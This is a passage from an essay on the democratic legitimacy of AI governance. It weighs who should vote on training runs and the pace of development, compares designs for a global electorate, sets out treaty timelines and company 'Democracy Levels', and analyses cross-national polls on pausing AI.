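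Saunders's approach also needs someone to judge whether an action would injure outsiders. If the group makes that judgment, outsiders have to trust it to rule against itself.

### Interests that nobody can vote to defend

The main objection to offering outsiders consideration instead of a vote is that decision-makers tend to neglect the interests of people who cannot punish them. Outsiders would also find it hard to prove the neglect.

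Suppose the invented training run now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Its expected cost to the whole world is 8 trillion dollars, against a commercial gain of 4 trillion. If the voters of a country with 4 per cent of the world's population make the decision, and half of the gain stays there, they gain 2 trillion dollars and bear 0.32 trillion of the expected cost. People elsewhere also gain 2 trillion, but they bear the remaining 7.68 trillion.

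If the voters give everyone's interests equal weight, they will reject the run, because the world as a whole loses 4 trillion dollars. If they count a foreigner's interests for a quarter as much as a citizen's, they will approve it, because the weighted total is a gain of about 0.26 trillion. They could still truthfully say that they had considered everybody. The decision switches to approval when the weight falls below about 30 per cent, and nobody abroad could check what weight the voters had used.

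People without votes do not always fare badly, though. Carens points out that permanent residents of democratic states now have almost all the legal rights of citizens, apart from voting and standing for office. Many therefore choose not to become citizens. The difference in rights was much larger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and it narrowed even though these residents still could not vote in national elections. But permanent residents live among voters, work for them and can use the same courts. The Marshall Islanders, who were much further from the people who decided to test bombs near them, fared much worse.

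The case for a vote is strongest where people lack other protection. Someone in Kenya cannot easily sue an American laboratory, go on strike against it or move out of its reach. If that remains true, a right to have her interests considered would do little to protect her without some power to enforce it, though that power need not be a vote.

### Different rules for different functions

The same person may have a strong claim over one institution that governs AI and a weak claim over another. Erman (2018), in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, proposes five principles of legitimacy that vary with what an institution does, such as making laws, making policy, implementing decisions or monitoring compliance.

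The UN's scientific panel on AI gathers evidence but makes no binding rules, while a treaty body that set a legal ceiling on training runs would bind companies everywhere. An approach like Erman's could require mainly competence and independence of the panel, and require the treaty body to be authorized by the people who would live under its rules. This is more plausible than requiring a world election for both.

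The difficulty is that advising can turn into deciding. The weighted vote on the invented training run, for example, depended heavily on the estimated risk, so experts who supply such an estimate may largely determine the result even though they are formally only advising.

In their comment on tech companies, Erman and Furendal apply these ideas to AI and write that, for AI governance to be democratic, the people affected by the technology should decide its goals collectively. They object to judging proposals only by results, because a debate about whether a pause would do more good than harm, for instance, leaves out who put the pause on the agenda. Their definition of democracy, in which affected people have a direct or indirect say on equal terms, comes from a 2014 paper by Valentini. Her later argument is compatible with the definition but casts doubt on the assumption that every decision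 ought to meet it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) take a firmer position, assuming that legitimate global governance needs at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the existing governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires. They also think that handing some kinds of decisions to AI systems would make governance less legitimate.

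Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, stop short of calling for a world vote. They observe that AI affects everyone and say that it should arguably be under democratic control, but they hold that who should have a say depends on why people value democracy and what reasons they have to extend it to AI. This brings them fairly close to Valentini. Someone who values democracy because it treats people as equals has a reason to include everyone, while someone who values it because it makes governments answer to voters may prefer smaller electorates.

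Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, call for inclusive structures through which affected people can influence regulation. People can have influence without voting on each rule, since a citizen can influence a treaty by electing the government that negotiates it. This still gives her more than consideration, because she can vote against the government if it ignores her.

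### Setting the pace

Valentini determines who should decide by asking what a practice is for. That works well for exams, because people broadly agree on their purpose, but they disagree about the purpose of AI development. If it is an ordinary business, company managers should set its pace. If it is a branch of national defence, governments should. If it is a change to everyone's way of life, everyone has some claim. The choice of purpose therefore largely determines who should decide, and her method does not specify who makes that choice.

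Suppose several governments propose a two-year ceiling on the computing power used in any training run. Security is one reason to include everyone in that decision, since people everywhere would face the danger of a faster pace, including those who would receive none of the profits. Equality is another, because nobody has a special right to decide how quickly everyone else's life should change. People's interests differ by age and health, as the calculations about years of life suggest, so a small group of officials or executives is unlikely to share them all.

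Other values count against a worldwide vote. Officials might need to change the ceiling within weeks as evidence arrives, and most voters have no way to judge a particular number. In countries whose governments punish dissent, people might vote only as the government wanted. Security could also favour letting a smaller group decide, if a large majority far from the most immediate danger voted to lift a limit that protected the people closest to it.

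Most of these objections are reasons not to ask billions of people to choose the number, but they give less support to the view that only Americans and Chinese should decide whether to have a limit or how much danger is too much.

### Choosing a system's aims

The values favour giving only a narrow group a vote on most of an assistant's everyday behaviour. Whether it jokes and how it gives advice on a divorce matter mainly to the person using it. A stranger who dislikes the advice has no better claim to a vote than a rejected suitor has to a say in whom someone marries. Variety is also valuable here, because people who want different things can use different assistants.

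Carens's point about marriage law applies to these choices. If a few companies supply nearly all assistants and give them similar rules, users choose freely, but from options they did nothing to shape. That supports public rules about the market, such as a right to switch providers without losing one's data, but not a worldwide ballot on how an assistant should talk.

The case for giving affected people a vote is stronger when a system is so powerful that nobody can avoid it. Suppose a system runs a country's payments and power grid, and its owner orders it to cut off the opposition before an election. The law should forbid this whoever is in the electorate, because no majority could make it acceptable. But even with the worst aims forbidden, people could reasonably disagree about other questions, such as whether the system should follow a court or an elected minister when the two conflict.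 Everyone under the system would have to live with the answer, and equality and protection against lasting power both favour including all of them in that decision.

*The Right to AI* makes a broader claim, that citizens must have the right to deliberate on the use of data, on algorithms' objectives and on how people can obtain redress. Its argument starts from everyone a decision affects but gives the right only to citizens, which may exclude a Kenyan who is denied a loan because of a foreign company's model. Citizens could also have this right while someone else chose the objectives.

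Including people in these choices looks feasible. Lackner and colleagues (2026) propose using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences, to bring collective input into several stages of building a model, including data collection, the design of its objectives and later alignment.

### When including people is impossible

Feasibility matters because Valentini accepts that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the United States could not have given her a vote for president, it did not wrong her by leaving her out. Britain could have included her in the referendum, so it may have wronged her.

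This test gives an uncomfortable result for AI. A company could include far more people when it chooses an assistant's aims, so those left out could complain if they had a good claim to take part. But nobody can hold a free worldwide vote on the pace of AI development this year, so by this test, not giving Kenyans a vote on it does not wrong them, even though the pace may affect them far more than how an assistant behaves.

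The test does not fully excuse the people deciding when a full vote is impossible. They can still publish their estimates of the danger and negotiate with governments outside the race, and they may wrong outsiders by refusing. Sometimes they have also made the vote impossible themselves. A lender still has a complaint against a borrower who cannot repay because he gambled away his wages, and outsiders would have a similar complaint against developers who left no time to organize a vote.

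Being unable to ask people does not by itself give anyone else the right to act. A surgeon who cannot ask a patient about a minor operation should wait, though she may go ahead if the patient would otherwise die. A US presidential election cannot wait until the whole world can take part, because somebody has to be president, but most training runs can wait. The pace of development is a harder case, because if nobody decides on it, competing companies set it anyway. People whom governments cannot yet include in a vote could still reasonably object if those governments left the pace to the companies.

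## How a worldwide electorate could be built

Nobody has ever held a worldwide vote, and Dahl wrote in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that even an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". In an October 1999 lecture, *The Past and Future of Democracy*, he predicted that officials and political elites would keep running these bodies by bargaining with one another, within the very wide limits that treaties set.

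### Whether there is a world people

Size is one reason for doubt. A citizen can speak at a town meeting, but if the world elected an assembly of 800 members, each of them would represent about 10 million people. The average member of the US House of Representatives represents fewer than 800,000. Voters also find it harder to follow decisions made far away. Dahl thought that public policy, including foreign affairs, was becoming so complex that schools, newspapers and election campaigns no longer kept people well enough informed.

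Dahl's own account of the past is a reason to be careful with this argument. For about two thousand years, people generally assumed that popular government could work only in something like a city. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 knew they were going against this view. By the 1830s the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville could describe the United States as a large country that was democratic by the standards of the time. It relied on institutions that the old city republics had lacked, such as an elected legislature and political parties. Dahl wondered whether people a century later would think of national democracy as we think of the city-state.

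He also admitted that he had been wrong in 1971, when he called it unrealistic to expect a dramatic change in the number of democracies within a generation or two. By 1999 he counted about 86 democracies among some 192 countries. His forecast about international organizations has held up better so far.

Sceptics often sum up their doubt as "no global demos, no global democracy". In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini examines four versions of this claim, each with a different idea of what a demos is, and rejects all of them as reasons to give up on global democracy.

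One form of the doubt is about identity. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that people belong to one community of fate only if they care about each other's fate, and few people feel that way about all of humanity. If he is right, countries should reduce their effects on one another until each can govern itself. That is good advice about some kinds of trade, but countries can hardly do this with a technology that might kill people everywhere. Another doubt is that people in different countries have very unequal stakes in most decisions, as Christiano's idea of a common world implies. This is true of taxes and schools, but much less true of a training run that endangers everyone, where people's weights were nearly equal in the invented example.

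List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, argue that theorists have concentrated on who belongs to a demos and neglected whether its members could act together. On their definition, the members must also be capable of acting much as a state does if given democratic institutions, though they need not have those institutions yet. The population of a stable democracy passes this test easily, while the people of Yugoslavia failed it when their country was falling apart.

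List and Koenig-Archibugi propose two rough checks. One is whether majority opinion is consistent. The invented vote on the pace of AI development fails this check because its majorities formed a cycle, so nobody could say what the voters as a whole wanted. But consistency is not enough, because if the supporters of full speed grew to 51 per cent, the cycle would disappear and the public would be just as divided.

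The other check is whether people understand the question in the same way, even if they answer it differently. List and Koenig-Archibugi look at whether the options can be ordered along a line, for example from least to most cautious, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The score is the largest share of voters whose preferences fit a single ordering.

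In the invented vote the score is two-thirds. The people who want a ban do not fit the line, because they fear that a rival country will catch up and so rank full speed above a delay. If a treaty made the rival delay too, the people who want a ban would prefer the delay to full speed. Everyone's preferences would then fit the line, and the delay would beat each alternative by two to one. So a population can fail the check because of a circumstance that negotiators could change.

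The main evidence that such a change can happen is the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. In 1991 the UN General Assembly asked for a draft treaty. Some governments wanted a strong and independent court, others wanted the UN Security Council to control it, and others wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi think that in an early vote, each option might have lost to another by majority. Over the following years of talks, campaign groups gave legal advice to small delegations and brought officials together for discussion. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for the treaty, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

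List and Koenig-Archibugi had to use each government's position as a proxy for its people's opinion, which they admit is questionable. The case therefore shows that governments can move closer together, but only suggests that their peoples could. The United States and China both opposed the treaty, and neither has joined the court.

### Seven designs

Even if the world's people could act together, someone would still have to decide what form their electorate should take. The main designs differ in who takes part and in who represents people who did not elect their governments.

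| Design | Who takes part | Who speaks for people under unelected governments | Who authorizes the first rules | Which of the five decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | Governments, equally | Their rulers | Governments, by treaty | The pace, and limits on training |
| Votes by population | Governments, weighted by size | Their rulers, with many votes if the country is large | Governments, by treaty | The pace, and limits on training |
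| Double majority | Governments, counted both ways | Their rulers | Governments, by treaty | The pace, training, and the release of dangerous systems |
| World referendum | All adults | They vote themselves, if their rulers allow an honest ballot | Governments, or an organizer without a mandate | A specific question about training, release or handing over power |
| Elected world assembly | All adults, through representatives | Members they elect, where a free election is possible | Governments, by treaty | All five, including general rules about a system's aims |
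| Demoicracy (several peoples, each with a veto) | Each people as a unit | Their rulers, who would hold the veto | Each people, by its own procedure | Irreversible steps, such as publishing dangerous weights or handing over power |
| Random sample | A few hundred people drawn from everyone | People drawn from among them, if their rulers allow it | Whoever commissions the sample | A system's aims, and the wording of a question for others to decide |

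### Counting states, people or both

Many international bodies give each state one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. The 97 smallest members of the UN, with less than 5 per cent of the world's people, could outvote the other 96.

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), decides important questions by a two-thirds majority and others by a simple majority, though it usually looks for consensus. In 1980 it declared that smallpox no longer existed in nature. Samples of the virus survived in laboratories, and eventually only two official stocks remained, in the United States and Russia. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying them in June 1999. Shortly before that date, it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it allowed scientists to keep the virus for further research. It left the stocks in place again in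 2007, 2011 and 2014.

The Assembly did secure some oversight, with a WHO committee reviewing proposed research on the live virus and inspectors visiting both laboratories. But although nearly every government has an equal vote in the Assembly, it has not eliminated the stocks, which endanger everyone and which two of its members wanted to keep. Its resolutions on the stocks were recommendations, so neither country had a legal duty to obey, and each time the Assembly postponed their destruction, the virus stayed where it was. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the WHO. An assembly of this kind might have similar trouble with a dangerous AI system that already existed.

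Weighting votes by population removes the advantage of tiny states but gives more votes to undemocratic governments of populous countries. Xi's government would cast votes for 1.4 billion people who never authorized it to, instead of the single vote among 193 that it has under one vote per state. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist who found Dahl's pessimism convincing asked what democratic governance could mean in a body whose members differ vastly in population and are not all democracies.

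A double majority counts votes both by country and by population. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of at least 55 per cent of the member governments (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments, so three large countries cannot do it alone. Most laws also need a majority in the elected European Parliament. The EU adopted its AI Act under these rules, and laws passed this way also bind the governments that voted against them.

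The same thresholds, applied to all 193 UN members, would require support from 107 governments representing about 5.3 billion people. China and India have about 35 per cent of the world's population, so together with any two other countries they could block almost any decision.

The vote on the International Criminal Court shows how much the method of counting matters. Of the governments that voted, 81 per cent were in favour. But China and the United States voted against and India abstained, and those three countries had about 2.5 billion of the world's roughly 6 billion people. The governments in favour therefore represented at most 58 per cent of humanity, and the treaty would have failed under the EU's thresholds.

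The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for global decisions that keep pace with AI development. Member governments accept a schedule for cutting the use of listed chemicals and can later tighten it without a new treaty. They must seek consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

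The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the most important ozone-depleting chemicals, by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed that rich countries would stop using them almost completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Every UN member has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

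The parties to the Montreal Protocol have always adjusted the schedule by consensus, so it is unclear how well the voting rule would work in a dispute. The rule also applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A ceiling on computing power could work similarly, with countries able to lower it by vote but needing a new treaty to regulate something else, such as better algorithms. Companies found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly, which made it easier for governments to agree, but an AI company that wants to be first has no comparable substitute for a larger training run.

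### Asking people instead of governments

A world referendum would not rely on rulers to speak for their subjects, but it would be an enormous undertaking. India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held, had about 970 million registered voters and took six weeks. The world has about six times that many adults, and many countries have no reliable list of them.

Political rights would be harder to provide than polling stations. Dahl argued that a large democracy needs more than elected officials and fair elections. People must also be able to criticize the government safely, find information that the government does not control, and form their own parties and associations. Without these rights, a vote on AI in a dictatorship would mostly reflect the dictator's opinion. Counting those ballots would in effect give him millions of votes, but leaving them out would exclude people who already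 have no say at home.

Dahl also distinguished having political rights from using them. Surveys in Germany and the Netherlands suggested that people who say they value democracy mainly mean the rights, even if they rarely use them. Low turnout would therefore not be a good reason to dismiss the result of a world referendum if people were free to vote, but high turnout would be worthless if they voted under threat.

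An elected world assembly could handle questions too detailed for a referendum, and it could bargain across issues. Oxford University Press' *Global Democracy* (2019), a textbook case study, describes a possible system in which representatives of people around the world make some significant laws and policies without a world state. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* considers a more ambitious idea, a democratic world state. A modern state has police, courts and taxes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* explains. An assembly without them would need national governments to enforce its laws against their own companies.

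Such an assembly might start as the European Parliament did, with delegates from national parliaments. The European Parliament first met in 1952, but citizens did not elect its members directly until 1979, and it received most of its lawmaking powers after that. A world assembly could let each country switch to direct elections when it was ready. Seats for countries without free elections could stay empty or go to non-voting observers, but either choice would leave their people without a say until their governments changed. Reserved seats could give proxies for future people a limited role.

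A random sample would cost much less than a worldwide vote. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) favours panels chosen by lot, partly because organizers can run them for a population of any size, including the whole world, without an electoral roll. Everyone has roughly the same chance of selection, and the members can spend several days on evidence that most voters would never read. A fair draw of 1,000 people would include about 170 Chinese members. China's government would not choose them, but it could still stop them from attending or punish them for what they said.

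It is unclear whether such a panel can stand for a demos, because the other 8 billion people did not choose its members and cannot remove them. A jury is also a small group chosen by lot, but its verdict has authority because a state's laws gave it the job. A panel on AI would also need a source of authority. If a parliament or a treaty gave it a binding task, it would act for the people represented by that parliament or by the treaty's parties. If a company or a charity set it up, its conclusions might be an excellent guide to what people would think after studying the question, but they would not be the world's decision.

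### Several peoples, each with a veto

Every design that counts people combines them into a single total at some point, so an opposed minority loses. Another approach keeps peoples separate. Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a scholar of the EU, proposed in 2003 that the EU should be a "demoicracy" (from the Greek *demoi*, "peoples"), in which several peoples govern together without becoming one. In the strictest form, each people has to agree to any change in the common rules.

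Every EU country must ratify changes to the founding treaties. In June 2008 Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which contained the double majority now used in the Council. Ireland had fewer than one in a hundred of the EU's people, but its rejection stopped the treaty from taking effect. The other governments offered guarantees about Irish taxes, military neutrality and abortion law, and the Irish approved the treaty in a second referendum in October 2009. It took effect that December, two years after the governments had signed it. Critics complained that the Irish had to vote again because they had rejected the treaty. Supporters could reply that the veto had forced larger countries to address Irish concerns.

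For AI, a demoicracy would fit the mandate argument well, since nobody could authorize a risk on another people's behalf. But a veto held by an unelected government belongs in practice to its ruler, who might sell it. Someone would also have to decide which groups count as peoples. Kurds, who live in several states and have none of their own, might ask for a veto, as might Tibetans and Catalans. Disputes like the one over the Jura would then arise in many places at once.

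A veto for each people, like a veto for each person, could stop a dangerous release. But if limits on training also needed unanimity, a single veto could block them and let the race continue. Governments could therefore require less agreement for a limit than for an irreversible step. A double majority might be enough to lower a cap on computing power, while publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon might need the consent of every people, or nearly every one.

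### Who approves the first rules

Each of these designs needs a founding decision, which the new electorate cannot make because it does not exist yet. Most of the designs would require existing governments to write a treaty. Only people under elected governments would then have given permission, and only indirectly.

American history suggests a possible solution. Changing the first US constitution required the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. In 1787, delegates wrote a new constitution and declared that it would take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it, though they had no authority to change the rule. Almost all the voters who chose those conventions were white men, and many had to meet a property requirement. Later voters and legislators enlarged the electorate, and in 1920 the constitution guaranteed women the vote.

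A worldwide electorate could likewise start with a provisional membership that has the power to revise itself. People wrongly left out could join later, so the first list of voters would not need a perfect justification. Whelan's regress would be less of a problem in practice, because nobody would have to settle the membership for good before the first vote.

But the starting point still matters. Suppose a majority of existing members can admit outsiders. A provisional electorate of Americans and Chinese might refuse to admit anyone else, since more members would reduce its power. An electorate that included everyone would probably vote to keep everyone. Each electorate would approve of itself, so the power to revise the membership would not show which was right. The founders could reduce the danger of exclusion by writing into the rules a date on which outsiders join automatically, but they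 would still be choosing that date.

A provisional electorate also needs time to correct its mistakes. If it permits the release of a system that nobody can recall, the people it admits ten years later have to live with the result. It could reasonably be limited to steps that a later electorate could reverse, as many countries expect a caretaker government to avoid major new commitments. It could then set a temporary ceiling on training but could not approve a permanent transfer of power to AI systems. Even a temporary ceiling has some permanent effects, so this restriction would reduce the problem but not remove it.

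### How long it takes

International rules have taken very different amounts of time.

| Decision | Who decided | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution against financing terrorism, 2001 | 15 governments, with a veto for five of them | 17 days after the attacks of 11 September |
| Ban on most nuclear tests, 1963 | Three governments | Under two weeks of final talks, after almost five years of negotiations |
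| Montreal Protocol | 24 governments and the European Community signed at first | Nine months of negotiations, and 15 months more to take effect |
| EU AI Act | 27 governments by double majority, and the European Parliament | Three years and three months from proposal to taking effect |
| International Criminal Court | 148 governments voted | About seven years to agree a text, and four more to take effect |
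| Direct elections to the European Parliament | Nine governments, unanimously | 27 years after its predecessor first met |

Decisions by fewer governments have generally been quicker. The Security Council can bind every UN member within days if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members objects. The United States and China, both permanent members, could use the Council to impose limits on everyone else, and either could block limits on itself.

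AI systems have been improving faster than most of these procedures move. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time closer to four months. At the four-month rate, the length would grow nearly fivefold during nine months of negotiations like those for the Montreal Protocol, and about two million times over the seven years that the criminal court took. Nobody should expect the trend to last that long, but by the time negotiators finish a treaty, the systems it covers could easily be out of use.

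In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If governments began formal talks on an AI treaty in January 2027 and kept to the Montreal Protocol's timetable, they would sign it that autumn, and it would take effect in early 2029, after OpenAI's target date.

Governments could narrow this gap by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it formally takes effect. They can also let a few countries start and others join later, which is how the Montreal Protocol grew, though the founders then write the rules for everyone. With an adjustable ceiling, the parties could change a number quickly without having to describe future systems in detail. Most usefully, negotiators could settle how votes will be counted before anybody knows which proposal the voting rule will favour.

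None of this makes a world referendum or an elected assembly likely before 2028. A small group of governments might manage a temporary ceiling by then, and could promise to widen the electorate while it lasted. They might not keep the promise, since they would have less reason to once they had control.

### When a developer hands over a decision

A company could give up some of its power much sooner than governments could agree on a treaty. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies know more about their systems than regulators do and can act faster, and that AI's effects cross national borders. They propose a scale of "Democracy Levels", inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, to measure how far a company has handed a particular decision to the public. The table applies the scale to the release of a dangerous model, with a panel chosen by lot as the public body.

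| Level | Who decides on the release |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing the panel's advice |
| 2 | The panel, unless the company amends or vetoes its decision under a procedure it set out beforehand |
| 3 | The panel, with no company veto |
| 4 | The panel, which the company must convene whenever a stated condition occurs, such as a worrying test result |
| 5 | A system of public bodies, which also decides when and how to convene panels |

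Most efforts so far are near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model. The company removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues consider this arguably a move from level 0 to level 1.

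Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because its rulings bind the company, but only level 1 when it advises on general policy. A high level shows only that the company no longer decides alone, not that the decision is democratic, because the board is not representative of the public.

To reach the higher levels, a developer must tell the panel what it knows about the system, including facts it would rather keep private. It must also promise publicly to follow the result, and arrange its legal duties and technical controls so that a later manager cannot override it. Independent organizations must be able to check whether it complied. Ovadya and colleagues add that the panel must be representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Otherwise the company could bind itself to a bad decision, which for a dangerous model might be worse than keeping control.

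Even at level 3, a company need not follow a decision that is technically or legally infeasible. This exception is sensible, since a panel might ask for something impossible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever judges feasibility. A company could say that its duties to shareholders rule out an expensive delay. Ovadya and colleagues also allow a company to limit the transfer, for example to two years or until a model reaches a certain score on a test. For transformative AI, a limit based on test scores could end the transfer just before the most important decisions.

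Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions a company should hand over, but they see a stronger case for it when a decision affects other people, those people cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting the public. The decision to start a training run with a credible chance of catastrophe meets all three conditions, but a decision about the tone of a chatbot's jokes usually meets none.

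Their procedure starts with a question and a "constituent population" from which organizers draw the panel. The company usually chooses both. If it draws the panel from Americans, it has answered the boundary problem in favour of Americans, whichever level it reaches. It could instead draw the panel from the whole world without a treaty. The company is entitled to give up its own power to release the system in this way, but the people outside the panel would still not have agreed to the risk.

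## Whether a different electorate would decide differently

A company that draws its panel from Americans instead of from the whole world is choosing who decides. If both panels would reach the same decision, that choice matters less for the outcome. It still matters for legitimacy, because people outside the United States would have had no part in the decision, even if they agreed with it.

Nobody has put a proposal about transformative AI to either electorate, so opinion polls are the closest evidence. Most cross-national polls cover how people feel about AI or whom they trust with it, and only a few include a choice between courses of action.

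### Pausing or continuing, in six countries

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain for the news organization POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026. Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because the benefits are large. According to a Ukrainian article, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45.1 and 50.8 per cent chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6 and 39.8 per cent chose to continue. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, according to *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) on the Greek site topontiki.gr.

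These ranges are enough to determine the result without the exact figure for each country. Any weighted average of the six countries lies between the lowest and highest figures, so at least 45.1 per cent would choose the pause and at most 39.8 per cent would choose to continue. The pause therefore wins in the United States alone, in the three EU countries together, and across all six countries, whether they are weighted by population or given one vote each. It also passes a double majority, since it leads in all six countries. Among people who picked one of the two options, at least 53 per cent chose the pause in each of these electorates.

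Only the threshold for approving a pause could change the result. If a pause needed support from more than half of everyone asked, it would fail in Germany, and the result in Britain would be too close to call, with 50.8 per cent support and a margin of error of 2.2 points.

An electorate might also give one answer in a referendum and another through its president, who won votes on many other issues. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that he has resisted a slowdown because he fears China will gain an advantage. Even among people who voted for him in 2024, 44 per cent chose the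 pause in POLITICO's poll and 40 per cent chose to continue.

The six countries have about 660 million people, or 8 per cent of humanity. Suppose the pause led by 20 points in each of them, the widest gap the published ranges allow. If the other 7.6 billion people preferred to continue by two points, the world as a whole would vote to continue.

### Opinion outside the West

Many of those people seem to be more hopeful about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 of them, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

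University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, begun in November 2024. Of those surveyed, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation and 46 per cent were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that people in emerging economies were more trusting of AI and more likely to find existing safeguards adequate, even after adjusting for age and education. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so their voters could easily outweigh the West in a count by population.

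One survey about a policy choice supports the same conclusion. Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2025. Ipsos (2026) reports that they generally preferred encouraging progress in AI to protecting the industries it would disrupt. This does not contradict the POLITICO poll, which asked people to weigh progress against danger rather than against protecting industries. Someone could favour progress in the Ipsos survey and a pause in the POLITICO poll.

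People can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. Another Public First poll surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, June 2026). Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

### One question, five electorates

The best survey question for a fuller count is about feelings. Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Together, the countries have about 3.6 billion people and include India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, but not China.

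If a proposal to slow AI development were put to a worldwide vote, we could assume that people who are mainly concerned about AI would vote for it, people who are mainly excited would vote against it, and people who gave no answer would not vote. The result would then depend on people who are equally concerned and excited, who are the largest group in 18 of the 25 countries.

Let c be the share of people who are mainly concerned, e the share who are mainly excited and m the share with mixed feelings. If a fraction x of the mixed group votes for the slowdown, it passes when

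c + xm > e + (1 − x)m, which means x > (m + e − c) / 2m.

Weighting each country's share by its population gives a combined share. India has 1,464 million people on UN estimates for 2025, and 19 per cent of them, or 278 million, are mainly concerned. The United States has 347 million, of whom 50 per cent, or 174 million, are mainly concerned. The other 23 countries add 606 million mainly concerned people, which brings the total to 1,058 million out of 3,604 million, or 29 per cent. The same calculation gives 15 per cent for the mainly excited and 41 per cent for the mixed group, so x must be more than 33 per cent.

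| Electorate | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Equally both | Share of the mixed group needed for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 38% | None |
| Nine EU countries, by population | 37% | 16% | 45% | 26% |
| 25 countries, by population | 29% | 15% | 41% | 33% |
| 25 countries, one vote each | Ahead in 23 | Ahead in 2 | – | 31% |
| Double majority (55% of countries, 65% of people) | Ahead in 23 | Ahead in 2 | – | 46% |

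If the mixed group doesn't vote either, every electorate votes for the slowdown, because concern is more common than excitement everywhere except South Korea and Israel. If the mixed group does vote, the result depends on how it splits. If a quarter of the group supports the slowdown, it passes in the United States but fails in the EU, in the count by population and in the count by country (10 of 25 in favour). If a third supports it, it also passes in the EU, in the count by population (43.1 per cent to 42.7) and in the count by country (14 of 25), but it still fails under a double majority. If half supports it, it passes everywhere.

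The double majority is so much harder to reach because of India, which has 41 per cent of the people in the 25 countries. No proposal can reach 65 per cent of the population without India, and India would support the slowdown only if at least 46 per cent of Indians with mixed feelings voted for it. India also raises the share needed in the count by population, from 24 to 33 per cent.

American polls suggest roughly how the mixed group might vote, though they asked different questions and came more than a year later. If everyone who was mainly concerned also thinks AI is developing too fast, the Associated Press figure of 64 per cent implies that about 37 per cent of the mixed group agrees. That would be just enough for a slowdown to win in the count by population. But at most 51 per cent of Americans chose the pause in the POLITICO poll, which implies that almost nobody in the mixed group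 did. On the second estimate, only the United States would vote for the slowdown, by a margin that could be chance, and most of the other countries would reject it.

Adding China could change even the simple comparison between concern and excitement. In a count weighted by population, China's 1.4 billion people would put excitement ahead overall if it led concern there by more than about 36 points. That would be a very large lead, though Melbourne Business School found attitudes in China among the most positive.

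The choice of electorate might therefore decide a close vote on slowing AI. Americans are the voters most likely to approve a slowdown, so if the poll is a fair guide, a worldwide electorate could be less cautious than an American one. This runs against a common worry about leaving the decision to the country that leads the race.

### How far to trust the polls

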